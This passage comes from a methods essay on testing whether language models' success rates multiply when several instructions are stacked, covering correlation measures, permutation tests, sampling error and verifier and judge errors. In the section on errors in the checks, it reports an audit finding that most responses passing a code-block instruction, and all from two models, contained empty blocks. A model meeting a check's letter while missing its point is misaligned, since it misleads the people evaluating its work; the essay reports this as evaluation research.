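Vasileva also relies on the lack of negative phi values when she advises that no choice of instructions can reduce the collapse. She writes that instructions which are easier together would have a negative phi, but their phi should be positive, because failures that coincide raise the joint rate above the product.

Some pairs of instructions are therefore followed together more often than independence would predict. Across all lengths, models include a required table 64% of the time and a required bullet list 67% of the time. If those rates and a phi of 0.517 held for one model, it would follow both instructions in 55% of its responses, compared with 43% under independence. A developer choosing between two equally difficult instructions could raise the joint rate by picking the one that depends on the same feature as the others. The joint rate would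 rise because the failures would be concentrated in fewer responses, not because either instruction would become easier.

Phi also detects severe conflicts poorly. If a model always follows one instruction and always breaks the other, neither result varies, so phi is undefined. A median across 15 models would hide most conflicts that affect only a few of them, and the conflicts in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* differed greatly between models. Low phi values among screened instructions therefore do not rule out pairs that models almost never follow together.

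### The earlier version and the tests on images

The reported correlation has changed between versions of the study. In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Vasileva reported a mean phi of 0.017 for text, with 87% of pairs within 0.05 of zero, using 30 types of instruction and 14 models. The August version has a mean of 0.067, with only 54% of pairs in that range. In both versions, Vasileva describes the failures as approximately or nearly independent.

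The increase in correlation matters for long prompts. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.017 would raise the joint rate for eight instructions from 0.08% to 0.14%, while a correlation of 0.067 would raise it to 0.5%. The new instruction types may be one reason for the increase. Of the seven that the August version marks as new, four concern sentences, such as ending each one with a different word. The scoring also changed, since the answer tags were added to fix errors in the first version.

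The joint rates also moved away from independence. In the version with 30 types, the surplus over the product baseline disappeared by five instructions, but with 36 types it remained statistically significant up to eleven. The abstract gives a floor of about 16% for the per-instruction rate, but the floor was zero in the later fit to the pooled data.

The same abstract reports a second experiment in which failures were not independent, with a correlation of 0.89 between them. Ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, had to select items from computer-generated scenes under one to eight constraints. The experiment used 18 types of constraint, and programs checked 70,410 samples against a hidden description of each scene.

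With a correlation that high, multiplying the rates predicts a joint rate that is far too low. If a model satisfies each of two constraints half the time, the product is 25%, but the joint rate is 47%. With eight such constraints, the power rule gives 0.4% and the beta-binomial model gives 43%. The abstract does not report the joint rates, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

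Vasileva found that a single factor, which she interprets as perception, explains 87.9% of the variance in joint failures. A model that misjudges what is in the picture will probably fail every constraint that depends on it, just as a wrong sentence count breaks several writing instructions. Adding constraints therefore has little effect if the model perceives the scene correctly. The models with more than 60% perceptual accuracy barely declined as constraints were added, while those below 50% declined about as much as the text models.

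## How to test the prediction properly

Success rates may multiply for one model and not for another, and averages over strong and weak models can hide the difference. A proper test therefore covers one model and one set of instructions. It has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, its sampling settings, its limit on output length and the set of instructions.
2. Measure each instruction's success rate on one group of prompts, either alone or together with the other instructions.
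3. Multiply the rates.
4. Measure the joint rate on a second group of prompts with the same kind of tasks.
5. Compare the two figures, allowing for sampling error in both.

The sampling settings matter because bad ones can make a model fail every instruction at once. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and greedy decoding, it fell into repetition loops and used up its whole output limit on 907 of 1,245 tasks (73%). With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2.1% of tasks. A test of independence with greedy decoding would mostly have measured the effect of the loops.

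The tester should also assign instructions to tasks at random. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of video tasks, examines whether pairs of constraints fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. It does not assign the constraint types at random, and some pairs occur in few distinct examples. Two constraints could therefore fail together just because both appear mainly with difficult videos.

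### How large a gap chance can produce

A joint rate $J$ measured on $m$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{J(1-J)/m}$. For GPT-4o with ten instructions on ManyIFEval, $J$ is 0.21 and $m$ is 216, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{216}} \approx 0.028$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 27%. An error of three percentage points in the product, in either direction, would usually go unnoticed. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 1,450 prompts, even if the product were known exactly.

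The prediction does have an error, because it comes from measured rates. If the tester measures each rate $r_i$ on its own $m_i$ prompts, the relative standard error of the product is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-r_i}{r_i\,m_i}}$$

Suppose a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, measured on 200 prompts per instruction. The product of the ten rates is 60%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The rate of following all ten at once, measured on another 200 prompts, has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between the two then has a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of up to nine points.

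A forecast requires separate prompts, but a test of independence is more precise when the in-prompt rates and the joint rate come from the same responses. Part of the error then cancels, because an easy sample of prompts raises both. For ten independent instructions at 86% each and 216 prompts, the gap between the product and the joint rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. It would be more than three points if the in-prompt rates came from a different set of 216 prompts.

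### The permutation test

A permutation test uses the same responses for both figures and needs no formula for the error. For joint compliance, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each instruction, and mark every cell as a pass or a fail.
2. Count the rows in which every instruction passes.
3. Shuffle the marks in each column separately. Each instruction keeps its number of passes, but they land on different prompts.
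4. Count the rows with all passes again.
5. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times, and find how often it gives a count as extreme as the real one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why shuffling is valid for two variables. If they are independent, shuffling only one of them doesn't change the distribution of the data. *Reducing multivariate independence testing to two bivariate means comparisons* (2024) describes the same procedure of shuffling and recomputing for pairs of variables. With more than two instructions, each column needs its own shuffle.

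The table below shows invented results for ten prompts and three instructions.

| Prompt | Instruction A | Instruction B | Instruction C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 7 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 8 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Each instruction passes on seven of the ten prompts, so the product is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%, but the joint rate is 60%. In one possible shuffle, A fails on prompts 2, 5 and 9, B on 1, 5 and 8, and C on 3, 7 and 10. Only prompts 4 and 6 then have no failures, so the joint rate is 20%.

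This example is small enough to work out every possible shuffle:

| Prompts that pass all three | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13.1% |
| 3 | 39.4% |
| 4 | 35.7% |
| 5 | 10.1% |
| 6 or 7 | 0.7% |

Six or more successes occur in 0.7% of shuffles. Doubling that figure, to allow for departures in either direction, gives a p-value of 1.5%, so the invented successes are unlikely to be independent.

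The average over all shuffles is 3.43 successes in ten prompts, which is exactly the rate given by multiplying the three instructions' rates. The two always match, because shuffling gives every prompt the same chance of a pass in each column and removes any connection between the columns. The test therefore compares the joint rate with the in-prompt product and shows how far apart they could be by chance. It can't test the isolated product, because it uses no results from prompts with a single instruction.

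The test is simplest when every prompt contains the same instructions, as in the six-rule prompts of StyleMBPP. ManyIFEval's ten-instruction prompts contain different sets of instructions drawn from 15 types, so shuffling one type's marks across those prompts would treat its success rate as the same in every set.

The joint rate is also a poor statistic when it is close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows the StyleMBPP line limit in 2% of its six-rule programs, so shuffling could hardly change the number of complete successes. The tester can instead calculate how much the number of failed instructions varies between responses. If failures cluster, some responses have many and others have none, and shuffling reduces this variation.

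A chi-squared test, the usual test for tables of counts, works badly with many instructions. Ten instructions have 1,024 possible patterns of passes and fails, so most would never occur in 216 responses. *On the empirical multilinear copula process for count data* (2014) proposes a test of independence for such sparse tables that uses a different kind of resampling, the multiplier bootstrap. In a small simulation study, this test kept its rate of false alarms close to the intended level in every scenario. A chi-squared test produced slightly too many in some scenarios, even with simulated rather than standard critical values.

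Permutation tests also have good theoretical support for categorical data. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) proves that one such test for two categorical variables can detect departures from independence about as small as any test could. The proof uses a statistic other than the joint rate, so it doesn't show that the joint rate is the best choice.

### Chance failures and difficult prompts

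Shuffling across prompts can detect dependence but cannot show whether it comes from difficult prompts. To find that out, the tester needs several responses to each prompt.

Suppose one model always follows every instruction on half the prompts and never does on the other half. Another model follows every instruction half the time on each prompt. With one response per prompt, both have a joint rate of 50%. With five responses per prompt, the first model's responses either all succeed or all fail on every prompt, while the second model's do so on only about 6% of prompts.

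Repeated responses also make it possible to split the dependence between two instructions into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid \text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{within a prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(P(A \mid \text{prompt}),\,P(B \mid \text{prompt})\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The first part is the tendency of the two instructions to pass or fail together in the same response, given the prompt. The second is shared difficulty. A second permutation test separates them by shuffling each instruction's marks only among responses to the same prompt, which keeps each prompt's difficulty but breaks any link within a response.

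In the earlier example of a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, shuffling across all prompts gives an average joint rate of 34.3%. Shuffling within prompts gives 42.7%, the same as the true rate, so shared difficulty explains the whole gap. If the true rate were above 42.7%, the remaining difference would have to come from something that varies between responses to the same prompt, such as a wrong sentence count that breaks two instructions.

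This test requires random sampling because greedy decoding gives the same response every time. The results then apply only to the sampling settings used. In their main results, Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open-weight models and random sampling for the Claude and Gemini models. With one response per task, a failure by a Claude model may have been bad luck, whereas Qwen3 32B would probably fail the same task again.

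Harada and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini with three random seeds and found that its joint rates barely changed. But every run used the same prompts, and a different selection could have given a different rate, so the sampling error may not be small. Average rates also can't show whether the same prompts failed each time.

Vasileva came closer to a proper test by collecting five responses per prompt from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The repeated attempts improved results only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have.

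She argues that the low gain from repeated attempts is compatible with independence between instructions, because instructions can be independent within a response even if attempts at the same prompt are not. That is possible, but the low gain can't confirm it, because a single very hard instruction and difficulty shared across instructions would both produce a low gain. Her published comparison counts only whether any of the five responses passed every instruction. A breakdown of which instructions failed in each attempt could distinguish the two explanations.

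### Measuring the size of a miss

Absolute error is misleading when the joint rate is close to zero. With ten instructions on ManyIFEval, the in-prompt power rule predicts 0.06 for Qwen2.5-72B, where the observed rate is 0.02, and 0.82 for o3-mini at high effort, where the observed rate is 0.78. Both predictions are four points too high, but the first is three times the observed rate and the second is only 5% above it.

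The log ratio shows the difference:

$$L = \ln\frac{\text{predicted joint rate}}{\text{observed joint rate}}$$

One way to test the prediction is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and observed rates. This log ratio is zero when the prediction is exact, and predictions that are twice or half the observed rate give values of equal size with opposite signs. Unlike a correlation, it can also be used to detect predictions that are consistently too high. It is 1.10 for Qwen and 0.05 for o3-mini.

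Dividing $L$ by the number of instructions gives the prediction error per instruction. For Qwen, $1.10/10 = 0.11$, and $e^{-0.11}$ is about 0.90. Qwen's joint rate is therefore what the product would be if each per-instruction success rate were about 10% lower, in relative terms, than it actually is. For o3-mini, the figure is 0.5%.

An interval is even more important for the log ratio than for the absolute error, because Qwen's rate of 0.02 represents only four or five successes in 216 prompts. Even if the prediction had no sampling error, a 95% interval for the ratio of predicted to observed rates would run from just above one to about six with five successes, or to about eight with four. The prediction is probably too high, but the data do not establish that it is too high by a factor of three.

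If there are no successes, the log ratio is undefined, and an upper limit on the true rate is more useful. Eliav found that three of the models, when given 80 rules, produced no fully compliant essays in 160 attempts. That result is compatible with any true rate up to about 1.9%. When joint rates are close to 100%, the ratio of failure rates is more informative. If the prediction is 99% and the model achieves 98%, the log ratio is only 0.01, but the model fails twice as often as predicted.

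### Errors in the checks

Small verifier errors compound across instructions, just as small failure rates do. If every verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs and the errors are independent, a response that follows all ten instructions passes with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. The measured joint rate is then about 10% too low, so a true rate of 60% would appear as 54%.

More generally, suppose that a verifier rejects a share $f$ of correct outputs and accepts a share $g$ of incorrect ones. An instruction with true rate $r$ then has a measured rate of

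$$r' = (1-f)\,r + g\,(1-r)$$

The test of independence still works if the verifiers' errors are independent and their error rates stay the same in longer prompts. But a tester who measures the separate rates by hand and the joint rate with programs would mistake verifier error for a failure of the product rule. Even if the same programs measure both, the comparison can be wrong if a verifier reads plain prose correctly but misreads the tables or lists that other instructions require.

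Detecting a 1% error rate takes a fairly large sample. If a verifier accepts 300 out of 300 responses that people have confirmed as correct, the upper 95% limit on its false rejection rate is still 1%. Xu and colleagues could check for some false rejections with less work because they had a reference response for every task. After they updated their programs, the reference responses for three tasks no longer passed. They kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model.

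Verifiers can also pass responses that they should fail. Vasileva's audit found that 82.4% of the responses that passed the code-block instruction contained empty blocks. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. A verifier that rejected empty blocks would have failed GPT-5.5 on every prompt with that instruction. If all instruction types were equally common, that would be about one in six of the prompts with six instructions.

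She also describes the verifiers as "airtight", because no model passed all the instructions in any of her deliberately impossible prompts. This is good evidence that they can detect direct contradictions, but the empty code blocks show that they can still accept responses that miss the point of an instruction. The impossible prompts provide no evidence about false rejections.

A language model used as a judge can introduce much larger errors. On ManyIFEval, GPT-4o gave much higher joint rates than the checking programs did. If it never rejected a response that the programs accepted, it passed 57% of the failed responses to prompts with five instructions and 56% of those to prompts with ten. The overestimate therefore grows mainly because prompts with more instructions produce more failed responses.

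Relying on the judge's scores would also lead to the wrong conclusion that adding instructions does not make each one harder to follow. If per-instruction rates stay constant and successes are independent, doubling the number of instructions should square the joint rate. The judged rate was 0.815 with five instructions and 0.657 with ten, almost exactly the square of 0.815 (0.664). The rate measured by the programs fell from 0.574 to 0.213, far below the square of 0.574 (0.329).

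Even judges that usually agree can produce different joint rates. On the semantic part of ComplexIF, the closest pair of judges agreed on 94.5% of items, but they would agree on about 85% by chance because most items pass. With 5.4 judged items per task, a 5.5% disagreement rate scattered across items would affect about a quarter of the tasks. The average joint rate across the 14 models was 68.1% with Opus 4.6 as judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5.

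### Controls in the main studies

The table compares the three studies that test multiplication across several prompt lengths. The column for ComplexIF covers only its format instructions.

| Control | Harada and colleagues | Vasileva | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks at every length | Yes | No, but she compared difficulty across lengths | No |
| Separate prompts for the rates and the joint rate | Yes | No | Apparently not |
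| Measure of dependence | Error of the in-prompt product | Phi for 601 pairs | Surplus over the power rule |
| Uncertainty in the gap | Spread across models | Significance test on pooled data | Spread across models |
| Several responses per prompt | Three runs of one model | Five responses from three models | Only to select solvable tasks |
| Programs check every instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check on the verifiers | Reused IFEval's programs | Audit and impossible prompts | Reference responses |

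None of the three appears to have used a permutation test. The spread across models can't replace one, because all the models answer the same prompts.

Some of the missing tests may not require new responses, because Vasileva states that she is releasing the outputs of all 15 models. For each model, a researcher could shuffle each instruction's marks among prompts of the same length. For GPT-5.5 with six instructions, this would show whether chance could explain a joint rate of at least 50% when the power rule predicts 40%.
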